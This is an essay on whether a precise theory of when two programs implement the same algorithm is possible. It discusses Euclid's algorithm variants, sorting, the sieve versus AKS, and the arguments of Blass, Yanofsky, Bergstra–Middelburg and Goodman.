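# Whether a Theory of Algorithmic Similarity Is Possible

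## The relation being sought and the suspicion that it does not exist

An algorithm is a method for computing something, such as long division. A programmer may say that two programs use the same algorithm, a cognitive scientist may ask whether a computer model reaches its answers the way a person does, and a philosopher may ask whether a machine could carry out the same computation as a brain. These comparisons seem to rest on a relation, algorithmic similarity, which would hold between two systems when (or to the extent that) they compute in the same way. This relation has no generally accepted definition, and several computer scientists and philosophers have argued that it cannot have one. The dispute matters outside computer science because people have wanted to use the relation to settle questions about minds, beliefs and decisions.

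### Function, program and algorithm

The sieve of Eratosthenes, a Greek method from the third century BC, finds all the primes up to some number n. It lists the numbers from 2 to n, keeps 2 and crosses out every later multiple of it, then does the same with the next number not crossed out, which is 3, and so on. The numbers that remain are prime, so the sieve also determines whether n itself is prime. To find out only that, one can just divide n by each number from 2 to √n. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, describe this shortcut as a specialization of the sieve and point out that it takes at least on the order of √n steps. For a hundred-digit number, that is about 10⁵⁰ steps.

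Their own test, which goes by their initials, AKS, works by quite different means. Expand (X + 1)⁵ and the coefficients between the first and the last are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5. Expand (X + 1)⁴ and they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. The pattern is general: for any a that shares no factor with n, the number n is prime exactly when

(X + a)ⁿ = Xⁿ + a (mod n).

Checking all n coefficients would be even slower than trial division. AKS therefore first rules out perfect powers and small factors, then compares the two sides only modulo Xʳ − 1, for a suitably small r and a modest number of values of a. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no composite number passes, and that the running time grows no faster than about the 7.5th power of log n. Doubling the number of digits squares the work of trial division but multiplies the bound for AKS by only about 180, ignoring logarithmic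 factors.

Renaming one variable from p to q changes the text of a program for the sieve, but nobody would call the result a new way of finding primes.

An algorithm is supposed to sit between a function and a program. A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns outputs to inputs, while a program is a fully specified set of instructions in some language or for some machine. Programs that compute the same function are extensionally equivalent. A sieve program and an AKS program are equivalent in this sense, since both output "prime" for the primes and "composite" for the rest. Yanofsky (2017) describes these three levels in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist*. If Alice and Bob each write a mergesort, there are two programs and one algorithm, while mergesort and quicksort are two algorithms for one function, sorting. He also imagines a teacher who explains an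 algorithm to thirty students and gets back thirty different programs, all "essentially the same". Cognitive science has a similar distinction, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) attributes to Zenon Pylyshyn. He counted two systems as weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and as strongly equivalent only if they also share an algorithm and a functional architecture.

The standard ways of comparing programs miss this middle level. Extensional equivalence is too coarse: Doubrovinski (2025), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, notes that it treats a fast method for finding the cheapest network as the same as a brute-force search through every possibility. Identity of text is too fine, since adding a comment breaks it. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, rank four tests from loosest to strictest: same output, same bytecode (the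 low-level instructions into which a language like Python translates a program), same syntax tree, and same text. In one example, a program searches for whole numbers satisfying 2ⁿ − 7 = x² and returns the largest x it finds, which is 181. Another program simply returns 181. The two have the same output but fail the three stricter tests, which seems right. But Sohail and Ali also show that a program computing a² + b² and one computing b² + a² fail the same three tests. The ranking therefore treats swapping two terms of a sum as being as large a change as replacing a search with its answer, so none of the four tests captures the relation being sought.

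The method lies in what happens between input and output, which is usually described in terms of states and transitions. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. In a typical rule given by Yanofsky, a machine that is in state 32 and sees certain symbols goes into state 51, changes the symbols and moves along the tape. Moschovakis (2000), in *What is an algorithm?*, uses a more general machine, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a transition function that takes each state to the next, and provisions for stopping and giving an output. A state in this wider sense includes everything that affects what happens next, including the tape.

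Two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor can produce the same output through different sequences of states. In both, a state is a pair of numbers. One version subtracts the smaller number from the larger at each step. Starting from (30, 6), it passes through (24, 6), (18, 6) and (12, 6) to (6, 6) and outputs 6. The other version takes remainders, so it goes from (30, 6) to (6, 0) in one step and also outputs 6.

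### Four questions

*Algorithmic Similarity* (LukasM, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems safe), asks for a formal theory of when two algorithms are similar. Given two Turing machines that compute the same function, the theory should determine to what degree they use the same algorithm. Renaming variables should make no difference, but the sieve and AKS should count as fundamentally different. The post also discusses containment, simulations of the universe and physical systems. LukasM is unsure whether these are all one problem, but there are at least four distinct problems here.

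The relation being sought would give a yes-or-no answer to whether two algorithms are the same. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would capture this sameness "up to some precise equivalence relation". An equivalence relation sorts things into separate classes. Every program must be the same as itself, the order of comparison must not matter, and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Shore called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky", a judgment that Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich's *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2008) reports with some approval.

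People can disagree about whether a program implements even a famous algorithm. For decades, introductions to functional programming have presented a two-line program as the sieve of Eratosthenes. It takes each prime in turn and removes from the remaining list every number that the prime divides. O'Neill (2008), in *The Genuine Sieve of Eratosthenes*, argues that this program is not the sieve. The original crosses out multiples by counting along the list and never divides. *Calculating the Sieve of Eratosthenes* treats the avoidance of division as a side issue on modern machines. On that account, the essential feature is that a stream of primes filters itself as it grows, so the two-line program does embody the sieve.

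Algorithms can be more or less alike. Sohail and Ali ask for a distance measure that always places two implementations of the same algorithm closer together than implementations of different algorithms. Even a good measure would leave open the yes-or-no question of sameness. Someone would have to choose a cut-off, and being within a cut-off is not transitive, because many short distances can add up to a long one.

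LukasM illustrates the question of whether one algorithm contains another with a program F1 that outputs 1 if x is greater than y and 0 otherwise. A second program, P1, computes the absolute difference of x and y by calling F1 and then subtracting the smaller number from the larger. F2 computes the same function as F1 in a fundamentally different way, and P2 is P1 with F2 in place of F1. P1 contains F1 and P2 does not. One practical sign of this is that a mistake in F1 would break P1 but not P2. Yet P1 and P2 share an overall strategy, and both contain some way of computing "greater than", and a theory ought to account for those facts too. The containment is easy to see here because programmers write their code in labelled modules, but it can be very hard to find in a neural network, where training sets the internal workings.

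Containment runs in one direction, so it is a different relation from sameness. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, finds a related asymmetry in the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. The converse fails, because a program can find remainders in other ways. Seiller concludes that the two versions are neither equal nor disjoint, and he gives up the idea that algorithms are classes into which programs sort neatly.

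The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which the mathematical theory studies, from the concrete computation that goes on in laptops and perhaps in brains, and observes that the mathematics does not explain how the two are linked. A program's states and transitions are written down, but for a brain or a waterfall somebody first has to decide which physical conditions count as one state and which as two. Whether the system implements a given algorithm may depend heavily on that decision. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), what makes two physical processes implement the same method is still debated.

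### What people want the theory for

LukasM gives six reasons to care, some of them more seriously than others.

1. Someone points at a waterfall and declares that it is running a conscious human mind. The theory would explain what is wrong with the declaration.
2. People like to say that a belief is true when the map matches the territory. The theory would spell out "matches", that is, how a thing in someone's head can be enough like a thing in the world to predict it.
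3. Imagine a machine that is meant to produce as many diamonds as possible and that has learned its own model of the world. To compare possible futures it has to count the diamonds in each, so it has to find whatever in the model corresponds to diamond, in whatever encoding the learning process arrived at.
4. The paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes being an optimizer a matter of the algorithm a system implements internally, as opposed to its input-output behaviour. To apply that definition, one needs a way of classifying algorithms.
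5. In functional decision theory, an agent reasons by supposing that the mathematical function behind its decision had a different output. It therefore needs to know which other things in the world implement that function, or a part of it.
6. Computational functionalists hold that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation, and they owe an account of what running one amounts to.

On the last of these, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) shows why the wording matters. A computer simulation of neurons is a simulation because people interpret the numbers in its memory as membrane potentials or synaptic weights. This does not imply that the computer implements the same computation as the brain, and even less that the relevant structure belongs to the computer itself.

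The six uses do not all require the same thing, so a theory could serve one and be no use for the others. The waterfall example, the decision theory and functionalism depend on what it means for a physical system to implement something. Counting diamonds is a containment problem. True belief requires some notion of similarity, presumably one with degrees, and the definition of an optimizer requires a boundary around a family of algorithms.

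### The suspicion

After making the case for the theory, LukasM wonders whether the question makes sense at all. The worry can be reconstructed as an argument with three premises. The main reason for believing in the relation is intuition, which can mislead. Nobody has the theory. And the thing people are looking for would be so wonderful that it may be "just a magical dream". The argument concludes that the relation may not exist.

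I would not put much weight on any of these. The lack of a theory so far is weak evidence that none is possible, because most concepts that are now precise once had no exact definition. Before the 1930s there was no exact account of what makes a function computable, only a fairly robust sense of which procedures a person could carry out with pencil and paper. Turing's machines then matched that sense very well. The post's own example is information theory, which gave a vague idea a precise meaning. People tend to remember the successes, so these examples do not make success likely here, but they do show that an idea can stay vague for a long time and still turn out to have an exact definition.

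The hopes for a theory are a reason to distrust the list of uses more than the relation itself. Someone who badly wants to refute the waterfall claim has a motive to believe in a theory that would refute it. The teacher with thirty programs to grade has no such motive, and she still needs the idea of one algorithm behind them all. The premise about intuitions is stronger, since competent people disagree about the two-line sieve, a textbook case, though they agree that the sieve and AKS are different algorithms.

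The suspicion can shift the burden of proof. Nobody has defined algorithmic similarity, and defenders of a decision theory or a theory of mind that relies on it should not write as though the definition were a detail to fill in later. But the suspicion alone cannot show that a definition is impossible. That would take an argument that the requirements for one conflict, or that every candidate must fail. LukasM rejects the suspicion ("I don't believe so, but other smart people do") but still thinks that the criticisms deserve attention, because a successful theory would have to overcome them. One criticism described in LukasM's post is that a bucket of water implements practically any system if one groups its states in the right way. LukasM does not answer it there and promises strategies in the next post, but LukasM's profile page listed no other posts as of April 2026.

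### Four sceptical claims

The claim that there is no theory of algorithmic similarity can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

The claim that a theory of algorithmic similarity is impossible can mean that the relation such a theory needs does not exist. Blass and colleagues defend a version of this claim about sameness. They argue that although there are many equivalence relations between programs, such as having the same output or the same text, no precise one captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

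The bucket of water example suggests nearly the opposite complaint, that the relation holds between everything. If every physical system implements every computation, then implementation exists and the waterfall runs a mind, along with every other program, but nothing interesting follows from this. Replies usually restrict how states may be matched. In a comment on the post, for instance, Vanessa Kosoy requires the decoding procedure to be simple.

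A third claim is that the relation exists but cannot be computed. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, an earlier paper on algorithms as classes of programs, notes that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. Sohail and Ali say that whether two algorithms are meaningfully different is uncomputable in general, so they compare only programs that finish within a fixed time on a chosen finite set of inputs. A commenter on the post raised Rice's theorem, by which no program can classify all programs by any non-trivial property of the functions they compute. LukasM replied that the theorem is about functions, while the theory needs a much finer classification, and that a classification could be enlightening without being computable.

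Both replies seem sound. Undecidability does not automatically pass from a coarse relation to a finer one, since identity of text is finer than sameness of function and is trivial to check. Saying that no procedure computes the relation also presupposes that there are right answers. For example, a program either halts or runs forever on any given input, although no general method determines which. An uncomputable theory would be a problem for the diamond machine, which has to run the test, but a philosopher arguing about one particular waterfall might still be able to use it.

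Finally, the relation may exist only relative to a purpose. Blass and colleagues observe that a difference in memory use can make two programs different algorithms for someone programming phones but the same algorithm for someone programming full-size computers. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* goes further and calls the sameness of two programs "really a subjective decision". This is a milder claim than non-existence, since the question may have a definite answer once someone has fixed the purpose. It is a minor problem for programmers but a more serious one for functionalists, because whether a system is conscious should not depend on an observer's purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, expects similarity to be either a brute fact or subjective.

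A sceptic can hold several of these claims together only by applying them to different relations, for example by claiming that sameness between programs does not exist and that implementation in physical systems is trivial. In practice the claims are hard to tell apart. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle as holding that there is no "intrinsic, non-trivial way" to tell which method a physical system implements. This is the complaint about the bucket if the stress is on "non-trivial", but a complaint about dependence on the observer if the stress is on "intrinsic". A rule against far-fetched groupings of states would not answer the second complaint unless the rule had some basis other than the observer's choice.

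## The case against a single relation of "same algorithm"

Richard Shore ended his contribution to a panel discussion on the future of mathematical logic by asking for a formal definition of "algorithm". Under this definition, two programs, perhaps in different languages, could express the same algorithm, while other programs for the same function could express different ones. He also wanted a counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute exactly those functions that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Meeting his request would therefore require both defining a relation between programs and arguing conclusively that it is the right one.

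A relation of "same algorithm" has to be coarser than identity of program text and finer than extensional equivalence. Exact relations between the two are easy to define, but they can be useless, as "computes the same function and has the same number of characters" is. Blass and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that no exact relation matches what people mean by "the same algorithm". The machine models that make programs exact can erase the differences in dispute. Competent people disagree about particular cases. The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. A long series of changes, each too small to matter, can turn one algorithm into a different one.

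They consider only programs that run in separate steps, do a limited amount of work in each, and receive no outside input while running. This restriction strengthens their argument, because a relation that worked for all programs would also work for these.

### Euclid's algorithm in three versions

Their main test case is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Textbooks usually give the version that divides and takes remainders, but Euclid used subtraction. Another version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the divisor. For example, dividing 100 by 35 leaves a remainder of 30, but the nearest multiple of 35 is 105, which is only 5 away.

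| Version | Numbers produced from 100 and 35 | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 30, 5, 0 | 3 |
| Subtraction | 65, 30, 5, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 8 |
| Nearest multiple | 5, 0 | 2 |

All three output 5. (The subtraction version stops when its two numbers are equal.)

The subtraction run follows the division run in smaller steps, passing through both of its intermediate pairs, 35 and 30 and then 30 and 5, with other pairs in between. The nearest-multiple run goes from 100 and 35 to 35 and 5, a pair that neither of the other runs reaches. But the text of the nearest-multiple version is the closest to that of the division version, since the two differ in only one function. Comparing the texts and comparing the runs therefore give different answers about which two versions are most alike.

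Which of these differences matter depends on who is asking. A programmer cares about speed, and on the numbers 1,000,000 and 1 the division version takes one step while the subtraction version takes 999,999. A teacher may care that a child who can't yet divide can use the subtraction version. A historian would count only the subtraction version as what Euclid wrote. A mathematician may care about none of this, because every version works by replacing a number with a smaller one without changing the common divisors. The same reasoning covers polynomials if "smaller" means "of lower degree". Blass and colleagues think that most mathematicians would call either the division or the subtraction version the Euclidean algorithm, although people asked what the algorithm is usually describe division.

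Blass and colleagues also describe a procedure that they do think is really different. It keeps 100 and 35 fixed and starts a third number, z, at 100. If z does not divide 100, the procedure replaces z with the remainder of 100 on division by z. If z divides 100 but not 35, it replaces z with the remainder of 35 on division by z. It stops when z divides both. Here z takes the values 100, 35, 30, 10 and 5. The procedure comes from a proof that the smallest positive number of the form 100m + 35n, with m and n whole numbers, divides both 100 and 35. They say it uses a different idea, but they do not guarantee that everyone would agree, or even that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

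### How the choice of machine can settle the question

A relation between programs requires a fixed set of programs with exact meanings, which most programming languages do not provide. Languages change over time, and some do not fully specify what a program does. For example, C lets the compiler choose the order in which parts of an expression are evaluated, and no general method can determine whether that choice affects a given program.

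Turing machines are exact and never change, but they work at a very low level. If a machine writes the number 35 as 35 strokes, its natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, which makes the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm the same program. If the two versions are different algorithms, this program expresses both, and so fails to express the same algorithm as itself. Making the machine convert its input to decimal and do long division would keep the versions apart, but one would then have to decide whether the conversion changed the algorithm and justify using decimal rather than binary.

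Blass and colleagues avoid this with abstract state machines, a notation that Gurevich developed. A state consists of objects with functions and relations on them, and a program specifies which values to change at each step and under what conditions. The programmer chooses the basic operations, so taking a remainder can be a single step. Gurevich proved that every step-by-step procedure satisfying a few postulates has an abstract state machine with the same states, starting states and transitions. Blass and colleagues call two systems that match in this way behaviourally equivalent.

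Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that behavioural equivalence might already be the relation that Shore wanted. This relation is exact, but it separates the division and subtraction versions, since one does in a single step what the other does in several. It even separates two programs that differ only in their variable names.

Behavioural equivalence also does not distinguish programs by what they do within a step. For example, 63 yes-or-no questions can be arranged in a tree so that each answer determines the next question. One program follows a single path and asks six questions. Another asks all 63 and looks up the result in a table with a row for each of the 2⁶³ possible sets of answers. If each program does all this in one step, the two are behaviourally equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this result and hold that anyone who cares about the number of questions should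 write the programs so that their states record the questions asked.

This policy seems reasonable, but it means that the choice of what goes into a state already decides whether the two programs match. The point about machines is a limited argument against Shore's relation, because it shows that Turing machines with stroke notation are the wrong set of programs to compare, and Blass and colleagues themselves think that abstract state machines are an adequate one. But Seiller objects that abstract state machines do not distinguish algorithms from programs and come with no formal account of implementation. In his own framework one program can implement many algorithms, so it is not a paradox that a single Turing machine implements two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

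### What disagreement shows

Someone who invents an algorithm is more likely than the author of a later variant to say that the two are the same. But people also disagree when they have nothing at stake. Blass and colleagues compare a program that sorts numbers in increasing order with one that sorts them in decreasing order. These could be one algorithm with two ways of formatting the output, one algorithm applied to two orderings, or two algorithms. A similar question arises for quicksort, which picks an item from the list as a pivot, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and then does the same to each part. The pivot may be the first item, a random one, or the median of three, and it is unclear whether these are three algorithms or one.

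Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, call this argument from disagreement weak, because opinions are bound to differ while nobody has an exact definition. They are at least partly right. We should expect people to disagree about borderline cases of a vague notion, but such a notion can still have clear cases. People who argue over the nearest-multiple version of Euclid's algorithm all agree that the sieve of Eratosthenes and the AKS test are different algorithms. A definition could fit the clear cases and settle the others by stipulation, as definitions often do.

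Work on algorithms has not produced the kind of agreement that was reached on computability. In the 1930s several people defined computability in different ways, and their definitions picked out the same functions. Seiller describes the match between Turing's machines and Church's lambda calculus as a forceful argument for the Church–Turing thesis. Among the proposals for defining algorithms that Bergstra and Middelburg review, one identifies algorithms with classes of programs, another with a particular kind of machine, and a third with a function paired with a strategy for computing it. Bergstra and Middelburg find these views so diverse, and so full of loose ends, that there is little to build on.

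So the disagreements leave open whether there is a relation to find, but they make it hard to see how anyone could give the conclusive argument that Shore also asked for. A proposed relation could not be checked against settled judgements in the contested cases, and no rival definitions happen to agree with it.

### The same two programs for different purposes

Suppose program Q computes a function g and program P computes a function f. Both run in linear time, so doubling the input roughly doubles the number of steps. Both also use logarithmic space, so their working memory holds little more than a few counters. Blass and colleagues ask how one might combine P and Q to compute f(g(x)).

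The obvious way to combine the programs is to run Q on x, store all of g(x), and then run P on it. This still takes linear time, but g(x) can be as long as the input, so it no longer fits in logarithmic space. The other way is to start P without storing g(x). Whenever P needs a character of g(x), the combined program runs Q from the beginning until it produces that character, passes it to P and discards the rest. This uses little memory, but the running time grows with the square of the input length.

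Suppose an input has a million characters and P and Q each need one step per character. The program that stores g(x) needs about two million steps and room for a million characters. The program that recomputes it needs up to a trillion steps, but its counters take only about 20 bits each. At a billion steps per second, the first program takes about two thousandths of a second and the second up to about a quarter of an hour. To someone with strict limits on time or memory, these are two different algorithms, but someone with plenty of both might consider the difference "a mere implementation detail", as Blass and colleagues put it.

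They conclude that no single relation can serve all purposes. Bergstra and Middelburg suspect a bias in arguments of this kind. Complexity theorists often prove something about programs or machines and then state it as a result about algorithms, which can make it seem that programs for the same algorithm must share properties such as running time. One could reply that running time belongs to the program, in which case P and Q combined in either way would give one algorithm. But people ordinarily say of an algorithm that it has a running time, as in "mergesort takes on the order of n log n steps", and it would be odd to give that up.

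A better reply accepts that the answer depends on the purpose and denies that this makes the relation inexact. "Computes the same function, with running times that stay within a constant factor of each other" is an exact equivalence relation, and one can say the same about memory. Both relations separate the two ways of combining P and Q. A third, under which it matters only that both programs run in at most quadratic time, puts them together. Nothing is vague or subjective here once somebody has said what the comparison is for. The example therefore counts against one relation for everybody but leaves room for a family of exact relations, which Blass and colleagues do not really dispute. They themselves expect different purposes to give different notions of sameness. (Whether such a family would be enough for the philosophical uses of algorithmic similarity is a further matter.)

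The relations that are easiest to define exactly do not compare methods, which weakens this reply. Heapsort, which keeps the items in a tree and repeatedly removes the largest, has the same order of running time as mergesort, so a relation based on time alone would count them as the same algorithm, though textbooks treat them as different. Method matters most to people who want to extend an algorithm to new cases or use it in a proof. According to Blass and colleagues, these people care about the underlying idea, and "same idea" is much harder to define than "same running time".

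Seiller distinguishes two ways of specifying the operations in an algorithm. If they are particular operations on particular objects, then Euclid's algorithm for whole numbers and Euclid's algorithm for polynomials are different algorithms. If they are specified only by the axioms they satisfy, such as that one can always divide and get a smaller remainder, then the two are the same algorithm. Both answers are exact, but they suit different purposes. A programmer who has to store the polynomials needs to distinguish them from numbers, while a mathematician who wants one proof for both cases does not.

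### From mergesort to insertion sort in small steps

Even if one person with one purpose makes all the judgements, Blass and colleagues think the result may not be an equivalence relation. They have no serious doubts about symmetry. People say that a detailed program is "just the same as" the abstract method behind it and would hardly say the reverse, but if pressed they would probably admit they only meant that the program implements the method. The problem is transitivity, which requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

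Their example is how Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically. He divides the papers into small stacks and sorts each by insertion, putting every paper into its place among those already sorted. Then he merges the stacks in pairs until one is left. The number of stacks is always a power of 2, chosen so that the average stack has at least three and fewer than six papers. With 100 papers, that makes 32 stacks of three or four and five rounds of merging.

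He chose that stack size only for convenience, and using 16 stacks of six or seven papers would hardly change the method. Repeatedly halving the number of stacks leads to a single stack of 100, which is insertion sort. If the number is doubled instead, the method reaches 64 stacks of one or two papers, which is practically mergesort. If each change leaves the algorithm the same and sameness is transitive, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which hardly anyone believes.

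With 100 papers, this series has only seven members, and not all the steps between them are small. Sorting two stacks of 50 by insertion and merging them takes about 1,400 comparisons on average, while sorting all 100 by insertion takes about 2,600. Someone could reasonably reject that last step.

In other series, it is harder to find a step where the algorithm changes. Programmers often make quicksort skip any part of the list with at most M items, then finish with one pass of insertion sort. Changing M from 9 to 10 seems like a detail, but when M reaches the length of the list, insertion sort does all the sorting. The tree of 63 questions gives another series, if the programs keep a record of what they ask. Each program asks the first k questions all at once and the rest one at a time. As k goes from 1 to 63, the program changes from one that follows a single path to one that asks every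 question.

Even renaming variables, seemingly the most harmless change of all, can stop a program from working. Blass and colleagues imagine names as long as *War and Peace*. A real compiler has to read the names to tell them apart, and it will crash if they are long enough. If one lengthens the names a letter at a time, the point at which the program stops working depends on the compiler.

Real sorting programs take lists of any length, which complicates the exam example. If the stacks stay small however many papers there are, the work grows as it does in mergesort. If the number of stacks is fixed, the stacks grow and the work eventually grows with the square of the number of papers, as in insertion sort. Blass and colleagues acknowledge that one can keep enlarging the stacks, or keep adding more of them, without getting from one kind of program to the other. But a different series of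 small steps does connect the two. Suppose the stack size for N papers is Nᵃ, rounded, and a rises from 0 to 1 in a hundred equal steps. The series begins with mergesort and ends with insertion sort, and for a million papers each step increases the work of insertion by only about 15 per cent. Someone who treats the rate of growth as essential will say that every step changes the algorithm. Someone who does not must again explain how a chain of small changes can link two different algorithms.

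These series have the form of the sorites puzzle. Removing one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Most people conclude that "heap" has no sharp boundary, not that heaps do not exist or that a heap is the same as a single grain. The parallel conclusion about algorithms is that no exact yes-or-no relation can fit people's judgements at every step. If the relation holds at every step, it makes mergesort the same algorithm as insertion sort. If it fails at one, say when M changes from 9 to 10, it puts a boundary where nobody would have drawn one. This result counts against Shore's request, and it seems to me the best of the four arguments, because more careful judges and clearer purposes would not remove the problem.

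A series of small changes does not count against a relation that comes in degrees, because neighbours in the series can, without contradiction, be very similar while the two ends are not. Blass and colleagues mention another solution, which is to allow only a "feasible" number of steps in any chain of reasoning about sameness, as Petr Vopěnka's alternative set theory does. Degrees of similarity are simpler, but they require a measure. For heaps, one can count the grains. Blass and colleagues knew of no natural distance between programs, though Doubrovinski has since proposed one.

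### Two ways of settling for less

Yanofsky kept the exact equivalence relation and restricted the programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* deals only with descriptions of primitive recursive functions. Each description is built from a few trivial functions on whole numbers by three operations: doing one thing after another, doing two things with the same input, and repeating something a number of times that is fixed before the loop starts. Yanofsky then lists changes that leave a description "essentially" the same. For example, two unrelated processes can run in either order or share one loop instead of using two, and the first pass of a loop can be moved to before the loop. Two descriptions express the same algorithm if a chain of such changes connects them.

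This makes the relation transitive by construction, so its merit depends on which changes are on the list. Yanofsky chose these changes partly because most people would accept them and partly for mathematical reasons. In the original descriptions, doing f and g, and then h, is a different object from doing f, and then g and h, even though the computation is the same. Ignoring the listed changes removes such differences, and the descriptions then form a category, a structure in which operations can be chained together regardless of how they are grouped. Yanofsky proves that this is, in a precise sense, the most basic category that has both pairing and loops of this kind, so the list is less arbitrary than it looks. But as Blass and colleagues point out, pleasant mathematical properties do not make it the relation that Shore wanted, and Yanofsky does not say that they do. He expects other people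 to choose other lists for other purposes.

His restriction to primitive recursive functions also excludes some computable functions. Even Euclid's algorithm does not fit in its usual form, because "repeat until the remainder is 0" does not fix the number of repetitions in advance. One would have to rewrite it with a limit. He also offers no general way to show that two descriptions are different. He calls mergesort and insertion sort clearly very different algorithms, but leaves open how to tell when no chain of permitted changes connects two programs.

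The definition also depends on one language, while Shore had asked about programs in different ones. Yanofsky suggests extending it by treating a program and its compiled version as the same. This brings back the problem with Turing machines, because whether two programs are equivalent can then depend on which compilers are permitted. If a permitted compiler carries out division by repeated subtraction, it can turn the division version of Euclid's algorithm into the same program as the subtraction version, making the two equivalent.

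Bergstra and Middelburg call the claim that some equivalence relation captures exactly when two programs express the same algorithm "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis". They name it after Robin Milner because he seems to have been the first, in 1971, to treat algorithms as classes of programs. They replace it with a weaker hypothesis, that there is a family of equivalence relations which each capture "same algorithm" to some degree. They compare this with process theory, where researchers work with many exact definitions of "behaves in the same way" without insisting that only one is right.

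They then construct a member of the family. Their programs are lists of instructions that read and set single bits and can jump forward but not back, with a fixed number of input bits and output bits. Two programs are equivalent if one can get from one to the other by any combination of four changes:

- replacing the program with one that behaves identically when run
- exchanging 0 and 1 throughout in a register that holds intermediate results
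- renumbering those registers
- swapping two consecutive instructions whose order never makes a difference.

Programs in richer languages count as equivalent if their translations into such lists do. By this standard, a short program that does long multiplication with a loop expresses the same algorithm as a much longer one that writes out every pass, which is surely right.

Bergstra and Middelburg also show that it is too coarse to count two programs as the same algorithm whenever they go through matching steps on every possible input. For example, one program might evaluate a logical formula that is false for all values of its variables, and output 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Another might do the same evaluation but output 0 in both cases. Since the formula is never true, the two programs always take the same steps. Bergstra and Middelburg find it inconceivable that anyone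 would call them the same algorithm, because an algorithm can provide for situations that never arise. An acceptable relation therefore has to take account of more than the steps that programs actually take.

Their own relation is very fine, since equivalent programs must take exactly the same number of steps on every input. One unnecessary instruction is enough to make a different algorithm. If thirty students each wrote a mergesort program, most of the programs would probably not be equivalent. This strictness is odd, because they accuse others of attaching too much importance to the properties that complexity theorists study. They acknowledge the relation's limits and say that they are still far from a definitive answer to what an algorithm is. They leave for later the problem of programs that represent the same data in different ways, which is hard because it requires deciding which of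 the resulting differences are inessential.

The two constructions also treat wasted work in opposite ways. On Yanofsky's list, computing two things and discarding one is the same as computing only the one that is kept. For Bergstra and Middelburg, the two differ because the first takes more steps. They had doubts about superfluous instructions, and knew of no view of algorithms that settled the matter. If each relation is only one member of a family, the two answers do not contradict each other. A programmer cleaning up old code might want Yanofsky's answer, and one counting steps on a small chip would want the other. But the two relations do not agree as the definitions of computability did.

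Both constructions also have difficulty with inputs of different sizes. In an earlier paper, *Long multiplication by instruction sequences with backward jump instructions* (2013), Bergstra and Middelburg suggested that an algorithm assigns to each input length a class of equivalent programs for that length. Yanofsky similarly treats a sorting algorithm as a choice of one description for each length of list. Neither requires the choices for different lengths to be related. A program that uses mergesort for lists of even length and insertion sort for lists of odd length would therefore count as a single algorithm, just as mergesort does, though most programmers would say that it switches between two.

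## Measuring how alike two algorithms are

Mergesort and insertion sort can be far apart under a distance between programs even if a series of short steps connects them. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so two programs connected by a hundred steps of length 1 can be up to 100 apart.

But it is unclear what makes any two things, algorithms or not, more alike than any other two. This is an old problem for treating similarity as a matter of degree.

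### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972; French translation *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). He argues that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we say in what respect. Any two things share some property and no two share all of them, so similarity can't usefully be defined as sharing at least one property or as sharing every property. Counting only the important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about where they are going.

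Goodman thinks that relativity is a bigger problem for similarity than for motion. Physicists can deal with the relativity of motion by naming a frame of reference, but he thinks that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. For example, "These programs are similar in that both take on the order of n log n steps" adds nothing to "both take on the order of n log n steps".

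The redundancy is not a problem for a theory of algorithmic similarity. The theory's job would be to supply the respects and their relative importance, and if it did, the word would be unnecessary. The dependence on interests is more serious. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's criticism seriously but reply that judgements of similarity can vary in systematic ways. In one experiment they describe, people judged a snake and a raccoon much less alike when given no context than when thinking about pets. In another, novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the principles behind them. Likewise, a beginner presumably compares the text of two programs, while an expert compares their methods. The experts' sorting is better for solving problems, but judging it by that standard already assumes a purpose.

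Goodman also shows that every pair in a group can be alike without the whole group having a property in common. Suppose one disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. The same can happen with sorting programs, if one combines insertion sort with mergesort, another mergesort with quicksort, and a third quicksort with insertion sort. Each pair shares a method but no method is in all three, so knowing exactly which pairs are alike would not be enough to group these programs into algorithms.

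### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if we count every respect in which things can be alike, instead of choosing some, every pair of things is equally alike. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

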